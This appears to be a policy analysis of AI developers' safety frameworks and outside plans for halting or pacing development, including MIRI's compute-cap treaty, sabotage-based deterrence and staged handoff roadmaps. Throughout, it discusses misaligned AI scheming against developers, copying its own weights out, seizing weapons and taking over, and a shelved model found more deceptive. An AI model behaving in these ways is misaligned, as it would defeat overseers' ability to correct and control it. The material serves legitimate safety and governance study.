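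The new version is stricter on paper in one respect. xAI now promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, while the earlier numerical limits applied only to deployment. Those limits were weak, but an outsider with access to a model could have run MASK and checked whether xAI was breaking its own rule. Outsiders can't check the new promise because xAI doesn't state what level of risk it considers acceptable.

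### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

These three companies need frameworks that fit businesses not mainly focused on building the most capable model. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and sell access to their own and other developers' models, while Nvidia mostly sells chips. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework still has all nine of the common elements that METR counted. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment each lack at least one. Nvidia's focus on particular fields of use suits a supplier whose customers build specialized products, but it is less suitable for a general model that customers could use for almost any purpose.

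### The developers without a framework

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had both promised at Seoul to publish one. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its finding does not cover anything the four developers may have published since.

Some of these companies take safety measures even without a framework. Z.ai has procedures for responding to incidents and some protections against threats from internal use. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team shares responsibility for safety with the company's security team, and the company discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment. The Institute lists no comparable progress for DeepSeek.

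The Institute attributes its reviewers' ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to China's regulations. Legal duties have an advantage over voluntary promises because a company can't drop them when a competitor catches up. But regulators may not have addressed a new danger by the time a model poses it, and a company that waits for their instructions has no plan of its own. The reviewers described this strategy for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

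The Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. European law may still require Mistral to act, because the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models apply whether or not a company agrees with the reasons for them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a risk management framework of the usual kind in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how the laboratory used it to assess models for risks that included cyber attacks, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February, in a paper with the same title. Chinese developers therefore have a local example to follow, but the framework does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

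### How their silence affects other plans

Anthropic commits to delay only if it is clearly ahead or can establish that a rival that has caught up has strong safeguards. It would struggle to establish this if one of these four companies caught up without describing its safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards before invoking its competitor clause, so the rival's silence would not be enough. Google DeepMind can weigh rivals' weaker protections in any release decision, but it would have little information about these companies' protections to compare with its own.

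Meta has no explicit competitor clause, but other developers' models influence its assessments. One reason it gave for releasing Muse Glimmer was that larger open models already had more knowledge of chemistry and biology. On a Meta test of the obstacles that usually stop biological attackers, an open model that Meta did not name scored 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for Muse Spark.

Meta's framework treats this problem inconsistently. Meta now decides whether an outcome is new enough to count by comparing it with a world without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release can't stop a danger from counting as new. But in its uplift trials, the comparison group may use existing AI models. If another company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the group can use it, and Meta's next model will appear to add less risk.

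## Outside proposals that rely on states to halt or limit development

Developers find it harder to keep to a safety plan when a rival is careless. A government can ease this problem by imposing the same rules on every developer in its territory, and governments could do so worldwide by acting together. Three outside plans rely on states in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, has drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more capable general AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and then agree on international rules. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang think states can restrain one another by threatening to disable rival AI projects.

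### Why there might be no second attempt

Developers expect to learn from failures, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. This works only if people can still correct the problem afterward. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would remove that ability. It might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

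Training sets a model's weights automatically, so developers can't write a goal into a model or be sure how it will act in unfamiliar situations, such as one where it could overpower them. The hardest alignment problems may therefore first appear in a model that is already too capable to correct. Developers haven't solved easier problems, such as jailbreaks and models that lie to users. No one can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so Scher and colleagues want to stop development well before that point.

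Google DeepMind's research plan relies on capability increasing in moderate steps, so that failures in weaker models warn of failures in stronger ones. The main uncertainty is whether the step to a model that could defeat its overseers will resemble the earlier steps. Experiments on weaker models can't fully settle this, because those models can't defeat their overseers.

Scher and colleagues don't fully defend their pessimism about alignment, but they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators in fields such as nuclear power guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These figures are opinions, but anyone who shares them can't rely only on a plan to learn from mistakes.

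### MIRI's ceiling on training

MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join later. A Coalition Technical Body would organize inspections and update the technical rules.

The main rule limits how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues chose this measure because a developer can estimate it before training. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.

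| Model or law | Training operations | Relative to MIRI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10 times |
| Models covered by California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than 100 times |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. About 30 of them exceeded it more than tenfold, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The treaty would therefore stop anyone from repeating GPT-4's training run.

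People could keep using existing models, partly because nobody can recall the ones with open weights. But the treaty would prohibit training any of them further with more than 10²³ operations, to prevent substantial improvements.

### Counting chips and checking their use

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find than software. MIRI's draft would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to house it in a registered facility under international monitoring. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could usually stay where they were.

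The 16-chip figure is consistent with the limits on training. At a realistic rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 16 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in less than three hours.

Governments would have 120 days to register existing clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. AI chip production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors.

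At registered facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner described it truthfully. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so chips with slow connections could serve users but not train a large model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

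Better hardware might eventually replace some inspectors. Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes chips that do a fixed amount of work and then stop until a regulator renews their licence. Scher and colleagues estimate that it will take another two to five years to develop controls that can resist a state's attempts to bypass them.

A state could still hide chips. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They schedule the registration of 16-chip clusters for the second year, long after the treaty's deadline.

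Even very high coverage could leave too many chips unmonitored. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a different deal between the United States and China, in which the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at audited sites. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, up to 15,000 of them could be elsewhere, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in under a day.

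A member that suspects another of hiding chips can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a ruling that it had broken the treaty. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty promises asylum, and decide for itself how to respond.

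### Progress that needs less computing power

Better algorithms could make the ceiling ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability level falls to a third each year. After four years at this rate, a developer would need only about 1.2 × 10²² operations (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴) to match what once took 10²⁴, and sixteen H100s could perform them in about nine days. A single discovery can also reduce the required computing power suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

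A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year. The 2023 draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. If the trend held, a model trained at that ceiling in 2025 could match a 2023 model trained with nine times as much computing power.

MIRI would respond by restricting research too. The treaty would cover research into methods that make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. If a breakthrough happened anyway, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the ceiling for thirty days.

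Governments would enforce the research rules by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor, but the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed. They dislike restricting research, but don't think limits on computing power can last without restricting research too.

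The treaty also becomes harder to enforce as models improve. MIRI focused on new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. Once a model can automate that research, inspectors must also check how people use finished models, which is harder and more intrusive. Developers are approaching this point, and in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated R&D. In the conference version, published under the same title that July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still believed the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

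### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI's treaty would therefore reward members with supervised access to chips and generally deny chips to everyone else. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

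MIRI based much of the draft on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea acquired them after leaving it. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be fatal for superintelligence if a single misaligned system could kill everyone.

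For this reason, the draft permits force as a last resort. Members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to minimize civilian harm, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

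A state outside the treaty has not agreed to this and might retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A country that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore give others a legal argument for attacking it, although the attack would still have to be proportionate.

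Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against dangerous technology, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think explicit rules would deter violations better and make the right to attack harder to misuse. Abecassis, a researcher who helped draft the agreement, compares the coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison depends on governments agreeing that the threat exists.

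### What a halt would cost

The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might want years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to count on AI systems doing the alignment research fast enough for a short pause to be sufficient.

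In the meantime, people would go without whatever benefits more capable general models would bring. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses to industry and financial markets, the end of America's lead in AI and the risk that inspectors leak secrets. To limit the losses, they would keep existing models available and allow exceptions to the ceiling for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Whether the delay is justified depends mainly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe and how much delaying it would reduce that likelihood.

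The possible rewards of AI also make a treaty harder to negotiate. The speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* acknowledges that states see far more to gain from AI than from the technologies covered by earlier arms control, but argues that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. A leader who believed this would have little reason to race to build one. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

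They outline a scenario in which the two countries first issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information and give notice of large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. They call this scenario hypothetical, not a recommendation. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, MIRI's researchers advise against smaller first steps that only keep a halt possible, because they think the situation is already out of hand.

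### ControlAI starts with national laws

ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. They propose three phases:

- **Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years.
- **Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue project.
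- **Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure and understand intelligence, and engineers use this knowledge to build powerful AI that is safe by design and stays under human control.

MIRI's proposed treaty starts with the two leading AI powers, but ControlAI thinks any country can begin. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* asks citizens to persuade lawmakers, officials and journalists in their own countries to support national bans, which would build pressure for a treaty. In a British trial lasting less than three months, more than twenty parliamentarians from several parties publicly backed the campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. That is quick progress, but supporting a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that could drive developers abroad. A British law also couldn't stop a company that trains its models in America or China.

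ControlAI's proposed laws would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, license advanced AI development and prohibit certain dangerous capabilities, including hacking and automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI would instead add safeguards for such capabilities. The capability prohibition would presumably make OpenAI's Astra illegal.

Before running a model, a company would also have to demonstrate that the model won't use forbidden capabilities. As with a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof, but at a very early stage. Developers mostly find out what a model can do by running it, and the science needed to know beforehand is part of the third phase of ControlAI's plan. Until that science exists, a strict regulator might have to reject most new frontier models. A looser regulator could accept tests in a closed environment, but the tests would then carry some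 of the danger.

The restriction on AI systems improving other AI systems has a similar difficulty. Developers already use models to write code and judge other models' answers, so a broad ban would disrupt ordinary work, while a narrow one might miss the start of recursive self-improvement. ControlAI also wants national regulators to be independent enough from politicians to shut down whole projects, which would be hard to arrange in China.

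### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It doesn't require states to trust one another or sign a treaty. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

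Suppose one country is close to building a superintelligence. A rival has reason to fear that the project will give that country overwhelming power, or that the country will lose control of the AI. The rival can sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack that ruins the training run. If the first country expects this, it has little to gain from racing ahead. Deterrence can therefore work even between governments that disagree about how hard alignment is, because a government that thinks alignment is easy still has reason to fear a rival's success.

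Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage one another's AI projects, and they suggest ways to make the resulting deterrence stable. They deny that they are calling for attacks, and they contrast their proposal with earlier calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

Deterrence can fail if a country doesn't notice a rival's project in time. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a breakthrough inside a data centre may look like ordinary work from outside. The same uncertainty might lead a country to attack a harmless project by mistake. The chip registers and inspections in MIRI's treaty would reduce these risks, but they require the cooperation that MAIM is designed to do without.

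*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down, but raises two further problems. The first is that better security could increase the risk of military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The second is that deterrence is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently. It might delay the most advanced projects, but someone would still have to use that time to make AI safe.

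### How the three plans answer the four questions

All three plans treat superintelligence as a problem for the near future. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts that AI will be able to automate AI research sometime between 2028 and 2033, after which it might become far more capable than people within months or a few years. They want governments to have a treaty ready before then. ControlAI warns that superintelligence could arrive in the next few years and aims to prevent it for twenty years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to start deterring one another soon, and the pace of AI development would then depend partly on how much each state feared sabotage.

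MIRI would measure chips and computing operations because it doesn't trust anyone to predict a model's capabilities. ControlAI would ban specific capabilities, so its proposed laws depend on tests that can detect them. MAIM works only if intelligence agencies can judge how far a rival's project has progressed, probably with less information than the developer has.

None of the plans includes a method for aligning a superintelligence. MIRI and ControlAI would give scientists decades to find a method, and MIRI would keep the halt in place if they failed. Deterrence also gives scientists more time, but nobody can say how much, because deterrence ends when one side thinks it can finish building a superintelligence before the other reacts.

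Under MIRI's treaty, either the United States or China could veto a monitored training run anywhere in the coalition, and any member could use force in an emergency. ControlAI would give legislatures and national regulators, and later international institutions, the power to stop development. Under MAIM, a rival government could stop a project without anyone's permission, and the developer might not learn of the decision until its systems failed.

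## Outside researchers' plans for a developer with little time

A treaty can't help a developer that is about to build dangerous AI before governments have agreed on one. Some researchers therefore start by assuming how much time there will be and who will be willing to slow down, then ask what would be best in that situation. For a company only months ahead of its rivals, they recommend taking risks that would be unnecessary if governments acted.

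### Four plans for four levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out plans A to D in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025). *AI 2040 Plan A thread* also lists him among the six people who wrote a long scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026. The AI Futures Project had previously written AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop.

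| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under a deal that each can verify | Years of safety work with AI at about human level |
| B | A government that will go further than regulation to hold rivals back, perhaps as far as sabotage | More time than the leading company could gain alone |
| C | A responsible company in the lead, perhaps supported by regulation at home | A lead of one to twelve months, spent mostly on safety |
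| D | A safety team in a company that won't slow down | Whatever the team can do while the company trains more capable models |

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of. He says governments would prohibit sudden leaps driven by automated AI research, and frontier training centres would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques.

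Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues. He also thinks they could probably solve alignment with enough time. If he is right about both, time is the most valuable thing a plan can provide, which is why Plan A comes first. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last for decades, so they might consider even ten years too short.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, reached a different conclusion after comparing four scenarios and what each would need to end well. They preferred building the means to halt AI development and then halting it, because this depended on the fewest conditions, according to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*.

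Plan A depends on politicians accepting an unfamiliar view of AI within a few years. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect superintelligence with China policy. If they did, the reader argued, they would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in control of such a dangerous technology. The reader said the scenario omitted this possibility. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

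### Plan C: when to spend a lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen also wrote an alignment roadmap for a company in the much tighter circumstances of Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reorganizes their notes, which they describe as a very rough draft. They assume that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but are inclined to continue and would accept a large risk of a takeover to improve their odds of winning.

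The roadmap has four phases. During the first, preparation, models are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research. This phase ends when AI speeds up the work of AI research about threefold. In the second phase, models do much more of the safety research, but the company must guard against scheming, in which a misaligned model hides its aims and works against its developers. In the third, the company pauses and uses most of its lead to work on safety. The last phase begins with a handoff to AI systems, which then do virtually all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions.

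By default, Greenblatt and Larsen would start the pause when models become capable enough for a handoff, meaning they could automate both AI research and technical safety research, assuming that further work could make them trustworthy. Waiting until then lets the company achieve more in each month of pausing, because models can do more of the work, and lets researchers study models closer to the ones that worry them most.

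This reasoning only works if the danger on the way to the threshold is fairly low compared with the danger beyond it. If a model could already defeat its safeguards before the threshold, the company would pause too late. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of this risk in Plan C to save time for making the handoff safe. They think scaling further before the handoff would probably gain little, because people would still have to understand and check the research, which would hold up smarter models.

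The company shouldn't use up its whole lead on the pause, because after the handoff the AI systems still have to make each new generation safe while rivals try to catch up. If their alignment methods turn out to require few resources, the systems can share them with everyone. Otherwise, they must stay ahead of the rivals or stop them through regulation, agreement or sabotage, all of which take time.

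Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and recommend it only because a less careful rival would otherwise reach the same point soon afterwards. They expect companies to behave worse in practice. A company would probably scale too fast and, without ever deciding on a handoff, lose track of what its AI systems were doing as people became too slow to follow.

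AI systems that take over strategy at the handoff would need good judgement on philosophical questions, which may be very difficult to achieve. One of the authors has since said, in a discussion of *AI 2040*, that they wished they had thought and written about this more carefully. A company following Plan C may have weeks to work with human-level systems before relying on them, whereas many people would have years to do so under Plan A.

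### Dividing a six-month lead, and a two-month one

Suppose a company reaches the handoff threshold on 1 January, and a careless rival will reach it on 1 July. The company's models make its safety researchers ten times as productive, and it pauses for four months. By 1 May it has done as much safety research as it would have done in 40 months without AI, and it still has a two-month lead. The numbers are invented to show how the parts of the plan depend on one another.

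After the handoff, the company's AI systems spend part of their time checking their successors. Suppose this slows them to four fifths of the rival's speed. The rival starts two months later and catches up ten months after the company's handoff, when each has made as much progress as the rival makes in eight months (10 × 0.8). If the company had spent all six months on the pause, the rival would have pulled ahead immediately.

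Suppose the lead is really two months, so the rival reaches the threshold on 1 March. The company could shorten its pause to a month and a half and keep the other half month in reserve, or it could follow its original schedule because it doesn't know how close the rival is.

| | Six-month lead | Two-month lead, known | Two-month lead, mistaken for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | 4 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |
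| Safety research before the rival catches up or the pause ends, in months of unaided work | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| Position at the end of the pause | 2 months ahead | Half a month ahead | 2 months behind |
| When the rival catches up | 10 months after handoff | 2.5 months after handoff | 2 months into the pause |

But shortening the pause may be the wrong response. Suppose the company needs 30 months' worth of research before it can trust its models with a handoff. With a six-month lead, it can finish that research in three months and decide whether to use the fourth month for further checks. With a two-month lead, it could do only 20 months' worth, even if it kept nothing in reserve. The pause could then no longer end in a safe handoff, so the company would need a different plan.

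A developer with little time could try to gain more from outside the company. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using AI labour to improve the technology for verifying international agreements, and showing governments the dangers so they become more willing to act. They also suggest military research that might extend a country's lead, but warn that AI systems could seize the weapons. A company with only two months would have to start much of this before it reached the threshold. Even then, governments might not respond in time.

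The company could also stop scaling, let the rival overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that the rival could use. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". The company would lose its influence over the handoff, but that sacrifice would signal to governments and competitors that it thinks the danger is real. The rival might ignore the research, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that companies can use this concern as a self-serving reason to stay in the race. They think chief executives would strongly resist being overtaken, but that accepting it could look obviously right in hindsight. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* likewise includes "self-destruction" among three outcomes for a developer it calls Magma, along with a long coordinated pause and AI making human researchers obsolete.

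In desperate circumstances, developers may also have reason to continue past the threshold before a handoff. A safety team in Plan D that can't stop its company might have to wait for more capable models before it can complete even basic preparations. Those models would give the team more help but would be harder to control.

With a longer lead, such as a year, the company could pause for a while before the threshold and still be several months ahead when it reached it. If security is poor and the rival depends mainly on stolen models and methods, slowing down also slows the rival, so the company loses little of its lead. It may then be best for the company to go no faster than the rival could without stealing.

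The example also shows a problem with Anthropic's current pause clause, which lets a delay end once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that waited until then would have little of its lead left for the period after a handoff. If it saved some of its lead for that period, it might have to end the delay before it could strongly argue that the risk was contained.

### A company that will give up only three months

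Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research set a stricter limit on delay in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined a company that expected to build artificial general intelligence by 2027, promised to follow his plan, and refused to accept a delay of more than three months. Greenblatt and Larsen's limit is the company's lead over its nearest rival, but Hobbhahn's company would delay by no more than three months even if it had a six-month lead.

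In the timeline Hobbhahn considered most likely, AI would reliably complete eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026 and replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. By 2028, companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He argued that even people who expected slower progress should give this timeline more than a 10% chance, and that companies therefore needed a plan for it. He assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment, governments would not agree to a major treaty, and nobody would stop racing.

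Hobbhahn thought a catastrophe was the default outcome unless a developer achieved at least two things:

- By the time a model can replace a top researcher, its weights must have at least level 4 security on the RAND scale. Otherwise a thief could take the model, or it could copy itself out, and the company could no longer ensure that anyone used its safeguards.
- The first model that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must not succeed in scheming. It could be honest, or the developer could detect its schemes or prevent them from succeeding.

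If both conditions held, the developer could use this model to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year and make its successor trustworthy. Hobbhahn expected the American government to help protect the project but left open whether the company's leaders would use the model for safety.

He sorted the work into two layers. The first covers what he considered indispensable: security, good tests, a much better understanding of scheming, and ways to supervise models or limit the harm they can do. The second is work he considered valuable but lower in priority, including better alignment training, continued basic research, publishing the reasoning behind safety plans, and a company culture that puts safety first. He doubted that a company could build such a culture in time, so he suggested restricting what most employees can do. He thought the most important part of the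 culture was for leaders to agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause.

Hobbhahn described his plan as a minimum and hoped that developers already had much better ones. He didn't estimate how much danger came from each source or how much a given budget could improve safety. He combined protections without evidence that they would fail in different circumstances. Defence in depth needs such evidence, because layers with the same weakness may all fail together.

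Hobbhahn wanted developers to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary use, and five times the cost in high-stakes use, to keep models' reasoning understandable. But his plan assumes a company that refuses to lose more than three months, and such a company may refuse that expense too. A plan for such a company therefore has to require little money as well as little time, and Hobbhahn didn't show that his does.

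### Could planning for weak will make it weaker?

If experts publish a plan for a company that won't stop, the company can describe racing as responsible because it is following their advice. Governments may also conclude that someone has the problem under control. The plan was written for a situation in which political will is lacking, and it could help bring that situation about.

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post found it reasonable to assume that governments won't act in time, but objected that this assumption excluded work that could make them act. In the commenter's view, a plan centred on governments would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, people trained to explain misalignment to senior officials, and proposals ready for when politicians became worried. It would also cover what the trailing companies should do if one company gained an unbeatable lead. The commenter thought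 political reactions were hard to predict, citing how quickly the United States passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

Greenblatt and Larsen have a good reply to much of this. They treat gaining time as a priority in every phase and want to use AI labour to make Plans A and B more likely. They also helped write the scenario that recommends Plan A. If politicians don't act, a developer that has prepared for that situation is likely to do better than one that hasn't. Preparation would also be useful under a treaty, because scientists would still have to make AI safe during the delay.

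But much of the AI labour the plan would use becomes available only when the company is already close to the threshold, which may leave governments very little time to respond. A company could also use the plan's reasons for continuing to train models as an excuse to keep training, then skip the pause, which would use up most of its lead. This misuse would be harder if the company stated publicly, before reaching the threshold, what would trigger the pause and how much of its lead it would give up.

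## The assumption that alignment work can keep pace with capability

A company that pauses so its models can do safety research is betting that the models will finish the research, and get it right, before anyone builds something more dangerous. Most of the plans depend on some version of this bet. They assume that models will improve in steps small enough for developers to fix the flaws in one model before the next is dangerous, and that AI will do much of this work.

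This assumption has three parts. The first is that each model resembles the last closely enough for lessons from one to apply to the next. The second is that researchers have enough time to fix problems before the next advance in capability. The third is that AI systems can do alignment research and people can tell whether they have done it well.

| Plan | Continuity | Time it counts on | Alignment research by AI |
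|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's research plan | Essential, and openly assumed | Enough to test each generation before the next | Will eventually be most of the work |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Needed, because evidence from earlier models informs each review | Enough for a review at every stage | Helps to find misbehaviour |
| Anthropic's policy | Needed, because full reports come every three to six months | Enough to act on each report | Helpful, but not a condition |
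| Hobbhahn's plan | Needed until a model can do alignment research | A delay of at most three months | Essential |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C | Needed up to the handoff | A lead of one to twelve months | Essential |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Governments would enforce it | About ten years | Important, with years to check it |
| MIRI's treaty | Not needed, because training stops well below the danger | Possibly decades | Not counted on |

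The less time a plan allows, the more it depends on automation. Hobbhahn's company can complete a century's worth of research in a year only if AI does nearly all of it.

Developers rarely defend the assumption at length. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that "with the right choices, we can make [AI's risks] very small". thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't.

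### Smooth progress can still bring sudden danger

A particular dangerous ability can appear quickly even if overall ability rises gradually. Suppose a cyberattack takes 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 0.7% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the next model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it will succeed in about 8%, making success about twelve times as likely. Real attackers can often recover from mistakes, which weakens the effect, but small gains in reliability can still make a large difference on long tasks.

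Overall progress may not be perfectly smooth either. In November 2026 METR published a graph of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which dprkay (2026) redrew in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay suspected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and that combination fitted the data quite well. With so few models on the graph, it is hard to tell a jump from a faster trend, but the two call for different precautions. A developer can prepare for a faster trend by testing more often, but that wouldn't help much if the next jump came within a single training run.

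Continuity in capability doesn't guarantee continuity in alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was more deceptive than the model it was meant to replace.

### How much time the forecasts leave

Under several forecasts and company targets, AI research would be automated within about two years. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028 that could advance both deep learning and alignment. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and got an earlier date.

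| Forecast or target | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Roadmap | Its systems automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Plausibly as soon as early 2027 |
| Todd's extrapolation | Claude leads Anthropic's research, and plausibly does nearly all of it soon afterwards | Mid-2027, then the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher | March 2028 |
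| Forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite | AI can automate AI research | 2028 to 2033 |
| Google DeepMind's research plan | Powerful AI | Plausibly by 2030 |

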